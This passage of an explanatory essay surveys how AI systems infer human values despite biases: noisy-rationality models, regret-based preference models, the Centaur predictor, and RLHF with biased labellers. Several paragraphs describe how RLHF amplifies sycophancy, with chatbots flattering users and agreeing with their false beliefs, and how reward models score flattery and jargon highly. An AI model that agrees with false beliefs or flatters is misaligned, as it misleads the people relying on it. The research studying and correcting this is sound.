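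The system jointly infers what each restaurant is worth to the walker, which ones the walker believes are open, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how erratic they are. It starts by treating all combinations within set limits as equally likely, then applies Bayes' rule. When someone heads for the café and ends up with a donut, the system infers that they are either very erratic or naive. If they are naive, the café must be worth more to them than the donut, but not by enough for them to resist the donut. When someone takes the long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed, they may be avoiding temptation, or they may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open.

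Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw the character choose the café twice, then rated four explanations of a further walk. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second experiment, people knew nothing about the character's past and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for the walk that ended in a donut and 40 for the long route. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The system's three most likely kinds of explanation were the same as theirs.

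The third experiment asked 50 people to infer what the character preferred from three walks, two of which ended at a donut shop and one at the café. Just over half of them (54%) said the character preferred the café. The system gave that preference a probability of 59%, because the long route to the café looked like an effort to avoid temptation. Without hyperbolic discounting, the system inferred a preference for donuts.

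The 59% is the system's confidence in the café and the 54% is the share of people who chose it, so the two numbers are less alike than they look. If all 50 people had been 59% confident in the café, all 50 would have chosen it. The 54% is 27 people, about what we would expect if they had tossed coins. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 points, but the usual 95% margin for a sample of this size is about 14. The result does show that many people don't just count visits, since counting would have favoured donuts. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain behaviour by temptation and false belief.

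Agreement with human judges can support a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that people share some assumptions about when others are being foolish, and one of these may be that giving in to the temptation of a donut doesn't prove you prefer it. If nearly everyone judges the walks this way, a system that does the same has probably learned that assumption.

But agreement doesn't show that the system is right about how people make decisions, because the judges could all be wrong in the same way, and the character has no real preferences to check against. There is some evidence that people overestimate each other's rationality. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models predict that people will choose more rationally than they really do, and concluded that people also expect others to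 act rationally. A system tuned to agree with human judges might make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues call for a different standard in future work.

### How people give feedback

When researchers teach volunteers the rewards for a task, they can directly measure errors in what a system infers about those rewards. They have used this method to study how to set β, the rationality parameter. Designers often use the same fixed value, such as 1, for every kind of feedback. But steering a robot through a task is harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so people will make more mistakes when steering.

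In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) fitted β separately for each kind of feedback by giving the person a known goal and measuring how reliably their feedback matched it. This also avoids the problem Pitis raised, that choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, because the system already knows the scale.

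Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A is worth one unit more than B, but the person picks B by mistake. With β at 1, the true reward function gives this choice a probability of 27%, so the mistake counts only mildly against it. With β at 5, the probability is 0.7%, and a single mistake can make the system reject the true reward function. They prove that this probability falls exponentially as β rises. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains one of the best explanations whatever β is, so a value that is too low mostly makes the system more cautious than it needs to be. They advise designers who are unsure of β to choose a low value.

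In simulations, fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, including short-sightedness, although a system that knew the exact bias often did much better. Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best value of β for an optimistic person varied a lot from one goal to another, so measuring it on a known goal was of little use for predicting it on the next.

A low β doesn't correct a systematic bias, either. It only makes the system take longer to reach the same wrong conclusion. In the first section's example, after ten days of smoking, a system with β at 1 calculated odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the smoker was better off smoking. With β at 0.1, the odds are only 2.7 to 1 after ten days, but they reach 22,000 to 1 after a hundred days.

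Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for five goals in a grid game with slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people nearly always got right. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for, since it could then rely on comparisons when demonstrations were poor. The sample is very small, but the result agrees with the simulations.

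Even a perfectly reliable person might not judge by the quantity the system assumes. In much RLHF research, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the system assumes that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a simple case where this assumption seems wrong. An agent has to reach a goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time.

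Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret, which here means how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible:

regret = value of the start − (total reward in the clip + value of the end)

The value of a position is the highest total reward the agent could still get from there. If the goal is five steps away, the start has a value of −5. After two steps towards the goal, the value is −3 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away, the value is −7 and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β at 1, the noisy-rationality formula applied to regret gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

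Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people who had learned to play a game about a delivery van. The regret model predicted the comparisons better, but neither model did very well. On average (geometric mean), the regret model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 57% and the total reward model gave it 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The choice of model mattered more for the rewards the system learned. With small amounts of data, the system learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving more often if it assumed regret. With large amounts, both models always succeeded. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model. Without those comparisons, a system that assumed total reward learned rewards that led to worse driving than random moves did.

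The trouble arises partly because adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. A system that assumes people compare clips by total reward therefore can't determine from such clips whether the reward for each step is −1 or +1. If it is +1, the best plan in the simple example is never to reach the goal.

The regret model assumes that people judge an agent's actions as if it will behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people judge by what they think the agent can actually do. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good choice for an excellent driver and a terrible one for a clumsy driver. Their formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

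P(clip 1) = exp(α × A₁) / (exp(α × A₁) + exp(α × A₂))

Here α plays the role of β, and A₁ and A₂ are the total advantages of the actions in each clip. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would normally do in that situation, if the agent then carries on in the way the person expects. If the person expects perfect behaviour, this model becomes the regret model.

To test whether such beliefs matter, Dandekar and colleagues showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

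The people who had seen crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the other person is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

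Watching crashes might also make people more nervous about driving in general, without changing what they think of this car. To check, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants what the car still needed to learn, and those who had seen crashes wrote more critical answers. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out general nervousness.

They also simulated what happens when a labeller misjudges an agent. An agent in full control of its moves earned 7.92 on average when the labeller knew this, and 3.47 when the labeller thought half its moves were random. An agent that did make half its moves at random scored −7.36 when the labeller knew this and −8.45 when the labeller assumed full control. But an agent that made 10% of its moves at random did better with a labeller who assumed none were random than with one who knew the true rate.

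In a simple setting, Dandekar and colleagues prove that an error of δ in the labeller's estimate of one action's value reduces the agent's expected reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this limit is a hundred times the original error, so the guarantee is fairly weak.

Someone who prefers the video of slower driving may value caution, or may doubt that this car can overtake safely. A system that can't distinguish these reasons could make a skilled car needlessly cautious. Modeling people's opinions of the car's driving skill could help prevent this mistake. A minimal human model would omit those opinions because they have almost nothing to do with people's wellbeing.

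### Training people to fit the model

Designers could also keep a simple human model and get people to behave more like it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They taught everyone the rewards and then tried to make some people judge clips by total reward and others by regret:

| What the experimenters did | People per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to regret? |
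|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number next to each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

In practice, a system can't display the numbers, because it would already have to know the rewards to calculate them. Teaching people is more realistic, but training in regret didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired people out. People were also fairly close to the regret model without any training, which left less room for improvement and supports the earlier finding by Knox and colleagues.

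In most of these experiments, the system learned better rewards from people who had been influenced towards its model. In one exception, people who learned to calculate total reward followed that model more closely, but the system learned worse rewards from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this happened because very different rewards can produce the same comparisons under that model. Training people to follow a model can therefore make the learned rewards worse if the model discards information that people would naturally have provided.

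Changing the question is the easiest of these methods. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a second version of the game, where chance affected the results, the experimenters asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where each path ended up, but the only significant shift was towards regret, which they hadn't intended.

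This is fairly harmless in a game, because the experimenters set the rewards and only want people to express them clearly. It is riskier when people are judging their own lives. A smoker may choose the day with cigarettes when asked which day has better immediate outcomes, but the day without when asked which reflects better decision-making. Whoever writes the question is deciding which of the smoker's preferences should count, which is a normative assumption.

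A designer could ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions and record the answers separately, which would give the system more information than either answer alone. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' lottery example, people say that winning is better than losing when they judge outcomes, but they may say that buying the ticket was a mistake when they judge decisions.

### Predicting choices

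The human models so far are simple formulas, but large neural networks can predict people's choices more accurately. Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on about 13,000 problems involving risky choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also rediscovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, in which each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The network also showed that the value people assign to an outcome depends on the context in ways that no theory had described. This complicates value learning, because a reward function is supposed to give each outcome a single number.

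Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to many kinds of task in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice and called the result Centaur.

Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the actual choices of people whose data was held back from its training, compared with 57% for specialised models from psychology and 56% for Llama without Centaur's extra training. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in some experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets, a gambling game with three options, and a set of logic questions.

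Critics doubt that Centaur models the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises related theoretical concerns. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that on one task from its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour about as well as a specialised model did, but didn't behave like people when it played by itself. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour less well than a specialised model did and made far more errors than people do, such as continuing to follow a rule after it had changed.

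Another criticism is that Centaur might rely on shortcuts, such as guessing that people will repeat their earlier choices. Earlier studies had found that it stayed fairly accurate on some tasks even without the instructions, or with nothing but a person's past choices. Oh and Gobet tested for this in smaller models they had trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, the models lost only about 16% of what they had learned when the instructions were removed. But when Oh and Gobet hid what people had seen and the feedback they had received, the models did worse than chance. This is good evidence that the models don't rely on past choices alone.

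Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters for familiar experiments. With suitable training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 new experiments, however, only three of the 14 trained models predicted people better than the best model without the extra training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), a follow-up led by Binz, reports more encouraging results on new tasks, where Centaur's training made it somewhat more like people. The average improvement was small (0.28 standard deviations).

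The same follow-up found that post-training, which turns a language model into a product such as a chatbot, consistently makes the model's behaviour less like people's. This matters because chatbots are the systems most likely to guess what people want. Liu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o and other models of its generation predicted people's choices, their predictions were closer to expected value theory than to real behaviour. Under that theory, someone offered either $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100 takes the gamble, because it is worth $50 on average, but many people would take the $40.

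Newer models may still overestimate how rational people are. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On questions about beliefs, advanced large models often answered rationally. The study tested the models' own answers, which may differ from their predictions of people's answers. But a model that reasons well about probabilities might well predict that its users will too.

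### Why better prediction doesn't separate values from errors

Suppose a future version of Centaur could predict every choice a smoker will make, such as buying cigarettes on Monday, promising to quit on Tuesday and smoking again on Wednesday. Those predictions still wouldn't show whether the purchase or the promise was the mistake. Models like Centaur estimate a person's policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even the complete policy fits every possible reward function. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the rewards inferred with the learned planner that predicted best were almost useless. Training on more choices of the same kind wouldn't help, because Centaur is trained to predict whatever a person did, wise or foolish.

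Prediction is still useful for finding where a simple human model fails. Oh and Gobet suggest using large networks to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. If a large network predicts some choices much better than noisy rationality does, the errors that noisy rationality treats as random must follow a pattern. A designer could then look for a missing bias in those choices, but would still have to decide whether the pattern belongs in the planner or in the reward function, as with the sellers' high prices in the mug experiment.

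An accurate predictor could also answer questions that would be tedious to put to people. Bernheim and Rangel's method requires knowing what a person would choose under many conditions, and Milli's requires knowing how they would rank many menus. A predictor could supply most of these answers, and the designer could then apply a rule such as "ignore choices made during a craving". The rule would still be a normative assumption, and the predictor would have to be accurate about situations unlike those in its training data, where Oh and Gobet found these models least reliable.

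Data from the same people across many tasks, which Oh and Gobet recommend collecting, might help more. In the data behind Centaur, participants can't be tracked from one experiment to another, so a model can't learn whether the person who is afraid of losing a bet is also reluctant to part with a mug. If someone's reluctance appeared in every setting and survived careful thought, that would be some reason to treat it as part of what they value, but if it disappeared whenever the question was reworded, it would look more like an error.

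## Training language models on biased judgements

Centaur only predicts people's choices, whereas RLHF trains a chatbot to produce more of what people choose. A consistent error in their judgements can therefore consistently distort the chatbot's answers.

### From judgements to rewards

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. Labellers compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, gives every answer a number, and training adjusts the network until its numbers fit the labels. The fit uses the noisy-rationality formula, which for two answers A and B becomes

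P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. Training minimizes the total penalty.

The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Another penalty, with weight w, keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this stage as

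new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / w)

The smaller w is, the more the rewards change the chatbot's behaviour.

### Why a fixed β can't correct a consistent bias

In a question by Tversky and Kahneman, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

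Suppose four people label this question and three of them prefer the biased answer. Let d be the reward of the biased answer minus the reward of the correct one. The total penalty is

−3 × log P(biased) − log P(correct)

This is smallest when P(biased) equals the share of labels that favour the biased answer, which is 75%. The formula gives 75% when exp(βd) = 3, so

d = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.10 / β

The biased answer is ahead by 1.10 when β is 1 and by 11 when β is 0.1. β affects the size of the gap, but the biased answer stays ahead for every positive value.

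The last stage of training then exaggerates the bias. If w is 0.25 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of the biased answer by exp(1.10/0.25), or about 81. The chatbot will give that answer about 99% of the time, although only three-quarters of the labellers preferred it.

### Letting β vary from label to label

Now suppose β can differ between labels. Let it be b for the three biased labels and c for the correct one. The slope of the total penalty is then

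c / (1 + exp(−cd)) − 3b / (1 + exp(bd))

At d = 0 both exponentials equal 1, so the slope is (c − 3b)/2. The penalty has a single lowest point, which lies below zero exactly when the slope at zero is positive. The reward model therefore favours the correct answer once c is more than three times b:

| β on biased labels | β on the correct label | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Biased, by 1.10 |
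| 0.5 | 1 | Biased, by 0.58 |
| 0.33 | 1 | Neither |
| 0.2 | 1 | Correct, by 0.74 |

For this to work, β has to depend on which answer the labeller chose. If a designer gives all four labels a low β because the question is tricky, b and c are equal and the biased answer still wins.

When β depends on the choice, the formula no longer describes how anyone chooses. In the last row of the table, its probabilities for the two answers add up to about 114%. The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence. Like Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to delete suspect choices, it needs a way to recognise mistakes.

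### A language model as the judge of bias

Horter and colleagues use a language model to recognise the mistakes. For each label, this judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the labeller's choice, and β falls as D rises:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

In their larger experiment, the threshold θ was 0.4 and the steepness k was 30. A label with D at 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, while one with D at 0.5 gets 0.05. The first β is 20 times the second, far more than the factor of three needed to outweigh a three-to-one majority.

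Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to expose biases such as anchoring and the fallacy in the Linda problem. Each question had one correct answer and one biased answer. They simulated the labels instead of collecting them from people, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

| Share of correct answers | Larger set (2,900 test questions) | Smaller set (21 test questions) |
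|---|---|---|
| Model without this training | 42.4% | About 41% |
| Trained with fixed β | About 1.8% | About 10% |
| Trained with varying β | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The results with fixed β fit the derivation. When Horter and colleagues used equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the model trained with fixed β gave the correct answer 47.9% of the time, close to an even split. With three biased labels for every correct one, it almost always gave the biased answer. Varying β helped at every ratio they tried, and the model still got 53.5% right when biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one. On the smaller set, they also tried a β that depended only on the question, and the model got 9.4% right, no better than with a fixed β.

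The comparison with the untrained model is less impressive than it looks because the untrained model did worse than chance, which is 50% with two possible answers. On the smaller set, the corrected model only matched chance, although the judge had picked out the biased answer 98% of the time. The corrected model's gain over the untrained model on that set was not statistically significant.

The method also needed some correct answers. For the larger set, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check the judge, and reversed its scores for any bias on which it was consistently wrong. They also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ.

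How well the correction worked depended on how reliably the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed β. For the four that it judged correctly less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores and calculated that the changes in β would still do more good than harm. But they didn't retrain the model on the noisier scores, so the four poorly recognised biases are better evidence of what happens when the judge is weak.

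### When there is no answer key

The most important limit of this experiment is that every question had a known right answer, while most questions about values do not. Probability theory gives the answer to the Linda problem regardless of anyone's preferences, but no comparable theory determines the right price for a student's mug or whether a smoker is better off smoking. If a language model labelled the smoker's choice biased, it would be relying on its own normative assumption, and its designers might not know which one.

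Horter and colleagues accept that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that shortcuts that save people effort shouldn't pass unexamined into a chatbot, because its users may accept its answers with little questioning.

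This is a good defence of correcting the Linda answer. It is weaker for patterns like loss aversion, which experiments have established but not shown to be mistakes. The restriction to well-studied situations also comes from the choice of test questions. In ordinary use, the judge would score every label, including those on questions no psychologist has studied.

### Building prospect theory into training

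*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach and builds a theory of human bias into the training objective. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The typical person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments valued a gain of x dollars at x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars at −2.25 × x^0.88, so gaining $100 counts as about 58 and losing $100 as about −129.

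KTO needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, not pairs of answers to compare. Where prospect theory measures gains and losses in dollars, KTO uses how much more likely training has made an answer, and the reference point is roughly how much the model has changed overall. Making a good answer more likely or a bad answer less likely counts as an improvement. As in prospect theory, each further step away from the reference point counts for less.

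To correct for loss aversion, a system would have to estimate it and remove it, as the doctor did with the unconscious patient's survey answers. KTO uses the labels without correcting them and is designed to maximise value as people perceive it, so it adopts the bias.

In practice, the method mostly leaves loss aversion out. Good and bad answers have separate weights, which are equal by default. After adjusting for the number of each kind, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers 1 to 1.5 times as much weight as bad ones, because this worked best on most benchmarks. A loss-averse person would give bad answers more weight, which Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest might suit tasks such as avoiding toxic text, where preventing bad answers matters more.

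The levelling-off is the main part of prospect theory that remains, and it does seem to be useful. On school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. Replacing KTO's curve with a straight line cut the score to 42.0%. But a better score in mathematics is weak evidence that the curve describes human values. Another explanation, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, is that the curve reduces the influence of labels that are very hard for the model to fit, many of which are mistakes.

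Ignoring odd labels helps with random error but not with a shared bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when labellers disagree about two answers, KTO with equal weights shifts the model towards the majority's choice, so if three labels out of four shared a bias, the model would shift towards the biased choice here too. They also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from how they judge gambles with money.

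*Humanline*, a follow-up by Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), deliberately adds another bias from prospect theory, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. It assumes that this distortion has the same shape for text as for money. With this change, models trained on a fixed set of answers followed instructions as well as models that kept generating new answers during training. The change also made training on mathematics more efficient, although human perceptions of probability hardly matter there. This suggests that at least some of the benefit has nothing to do with psychology.

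As with the mug sellers, whether a chatbot should adopt loss aversion depends on whether bad outcomes actually hurt more or people only expect them to. KTO can't distinguish these cases because its "good" and "bad" labels don't record how the person felt afterwards.

### Corrections tested on real judgements

Real labellers' biases are often mild, and reward models can exaggerate them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote chatbot answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair. On average, people slightly disliked the additions (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score answers with them higher (+0.36). Reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs.

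The training data partly explain this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original labellers chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn from such a small imbalance to treat jargon as a sign of quality.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding the unwanted feature to answers that labellers had rejected and training the reward models to keep rejecting them. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already favoured flattery less often than people did, and the correction widened that gap.

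Bharadwaj and colleagues call this an overcorrection, which is correct if the reward model is supposed to match people's preferences. But if flattery is bad for the people who enjoy it, a reward model that scores it lower than they would may be closer to their real interests.

Shapira and colleagues study a related bias, towards agreeing with the user, which drew wide attention when ChatGPT became too agreeable in 2025. They consider cases where a user states a false belief and labellers compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects the user. They prove that if the noisy-rationality formula fits the labels, and the logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer the agreeing answer is positive on average across these pairs, the reward model will rate agreement higher on average. Mild optimisation against that reward model will then make the chatbot agree more often.

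A few agreeing answers that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh a mild, widespread bias towards agreement. If labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds of preferring agreement are about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction.

Using public reward models, Shapira and colleagues found that on 30% to 40% of prompts containing a false belief, answers that agreed with the belief had a higher average reward than answers that didn't. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with such a belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. They haven't tested this in training. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the belief is false, so it depends on an independent source of right answers, as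 the judge of cognitive bias does.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each labeller is from how often they agree with the others. Their method estimates the true preference for each pair, scores the labellers against those estimates, revises the estimates by giving reliable labellers more weight, and repeats. Pairs on which reliable labellers disagree then count for less in training. With 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, the method raised one DPO-trained model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%.

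The method assumes that each pair has a true preference and that agreement between labellers is evidence of it. Both assumptions are reasonable when errors are careless and independent. But if three labellers regularly fall for questions like the one about Linda, and a fourth who has studied statistics answers them correctly, the method will probably treat the fourth as unreliable and give those correct answers less weight.

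Labellers could share a bias for reasons unrelated to the questions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of distressing work might change which answers labellers reward. If many labellers work under the same conditions, their judgements could shift in the same direction, and neither averaging nor checks on agreement would remove the shift. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data yet.

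### Separate models for different people

Some disagreements between labellers reflect different preferences rather than errors. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, a single reward model can't suit both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes two ways to represent such differences. One gives each labeller their own β, which assumes that everyone has the same values but some people express them more reliably. The other fits separate reward functions to individuals or groups, which allows their values to differ.

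Giving each person a separate reward function handles differences of taste well, but each function also learns that person's consistent mistakes as if they were values. For someone who smokes on three days out of four, a personal reward model with a fixed β would score smoking above not smoking, just as the shared model scored the biased answer about Linda higher.

A personal reward model that learns from a user's ratings of their own conversations might make flattery worse. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that chatbots become more sycophantic when the person who asks a question also labels the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it.

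If the conjecture is right, a designer could use people's own labels for matters of taste, such as length and tone, and labels from others for matters of fact. The choice is harder when a smoker asks whether quitting is worth the effort, because the answer depends on both medical facts and what the smoker cares about.

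## Surveys and direct measures of wellbeing

A person's biases affect both their choices and their ratings. One apparent way to avoid this problem is to measure how well the person's life is going and favour whatever raises the measurement. If a smoker reports a better life a year after quitting, then quitting was probably good for them, even if they had failed many times before. The system could work this out without a theory of craving.

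Answering a survey is also behaviour. People have to remember, compare and pick a point on a scale to turn their wellbeing into a number, and they can make predictable errors at each step. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, because a contented person who tends to give low numbers and a miserable one who tends to give high numbers could give the same answers. Direct measurement can still be worthwhile if errors in reporting are smaller than errors in choosing, or easier to model.

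### What the measures record

People answer life-satisfaction questions by judging their lives overall. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, quote one from the World Values Survey: "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" In other surveys, people report how happy they are.

Mood reports are narrower. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people many times over days or weeks to say how they feel at that moment. In the Day Reconstruction Method, which is less intrusive, people go back over their day and report what they experienced.

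Researchers can measure physiological signals, such as heart rate, sweating and stress hormones, without asking people how they feel. But these signals mostly show how aroused the body is, and both fear and delight can make the heart race. To find out which patterns go with feeling good, researchers have to compare the signals with what people report, so errors in the reports carry over to the physiological measures.

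The measures can give different results for the smoker. Nicotine relieves withdrawal, so the smoker's mood probably improves after each cigarette, and a system that maximised mood over the next ten minutes would give them cigarettes. But the smoker might also report low life satisfaction because they worry about their health. Choosing between these measures partly means choosing between theories of wellbeing, so it requires a normative assumption.

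### Remembered pain

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, compared the pain that 682 patients reported every minute during a bowel examination with the ratings of total discomfort they later gave from memory. For about half of the patients, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which made the procedure slightly longer but the ending less painful.

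| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average pain during the procedure (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The differences in average pain and length were small enough to be due to chance. Multiplying the two gives totals of about 99 for the standard procedure and 97 for the extended one, so a system that added up the pain at each moment would have rated them about equally bad. A system that relied on memories would have rated the extended one as better, although the extra minutes can't have reduced anyone's total pain.

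Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with pain at the end, but only 0.10 with the length of the procedure. Patients' memories of discomfort therefore reflected the pain's intensity fairly well and its duration very poorly. Patients were asked about total discomfort, which weakens the defence that they were reasonably describing how bad the pain got.

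Remembered pain may still be worth measuring, because it is associated with whether patients return for a repeat examination, which can catch cancer. Among patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. The extended procedure may have encouraged people to return (53% against 48%), but the difference was statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what it found. A system that only minimised pain would leave out the extra minutes, while one that also gave weight to the patient's future health might include them.

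Outside hospitals, too, people's most extreme and most recent experiences disproportionately influence how they later judge a period. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) found this in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, which compared 131,575 momentary reports from 1,889 people with their later judgements of the same periods. The size of the effect depended on how the question was worded, so better wording might reduce it.

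### Predicting feelings and getting used to things

People can report how something made them feel only after it has happened, but an assistant has to give advice beforehand. It could ask people how they expect to feel, but they often get this wrong, as the hungry workers did when they ordered snacks for the following week. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has argued that people making a choice also give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things like the size of a payoff.

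A system could avoid these forecasts by using reports from people who have already made the same choice. For the smoker, it could look at how former smokers feel a year after quitting. This assumes that the smoker resembles them. A language model could fill some gaps by predicting how people would answer, but *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that such predictions are less accurate in some places than in others.

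The timing of the question also matters, because people get used to things. If a system measures wellbeing a week after a pay rise, it may mistake a benefit that fades within a year for a lasting one. To avoid this, it needs a rough estimate of how quickly the effects of different events fade.

Some apparent adaptation may come from a change in how people use the scale. Suppose a man rates his life 7 out of 10, drops to 4 after an accident, and is back at 7 two years later. He may be as happy as before, or he may now compare himself with other patients and give a 7 to a life he would once have called a 5. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, a forum post, suggests asking people to rate their past again by their current standards. If the man now rates his old life a 9, he is using the scale differently. This check is useful, but it depends on his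 memory of how he felt.

### What a seven means

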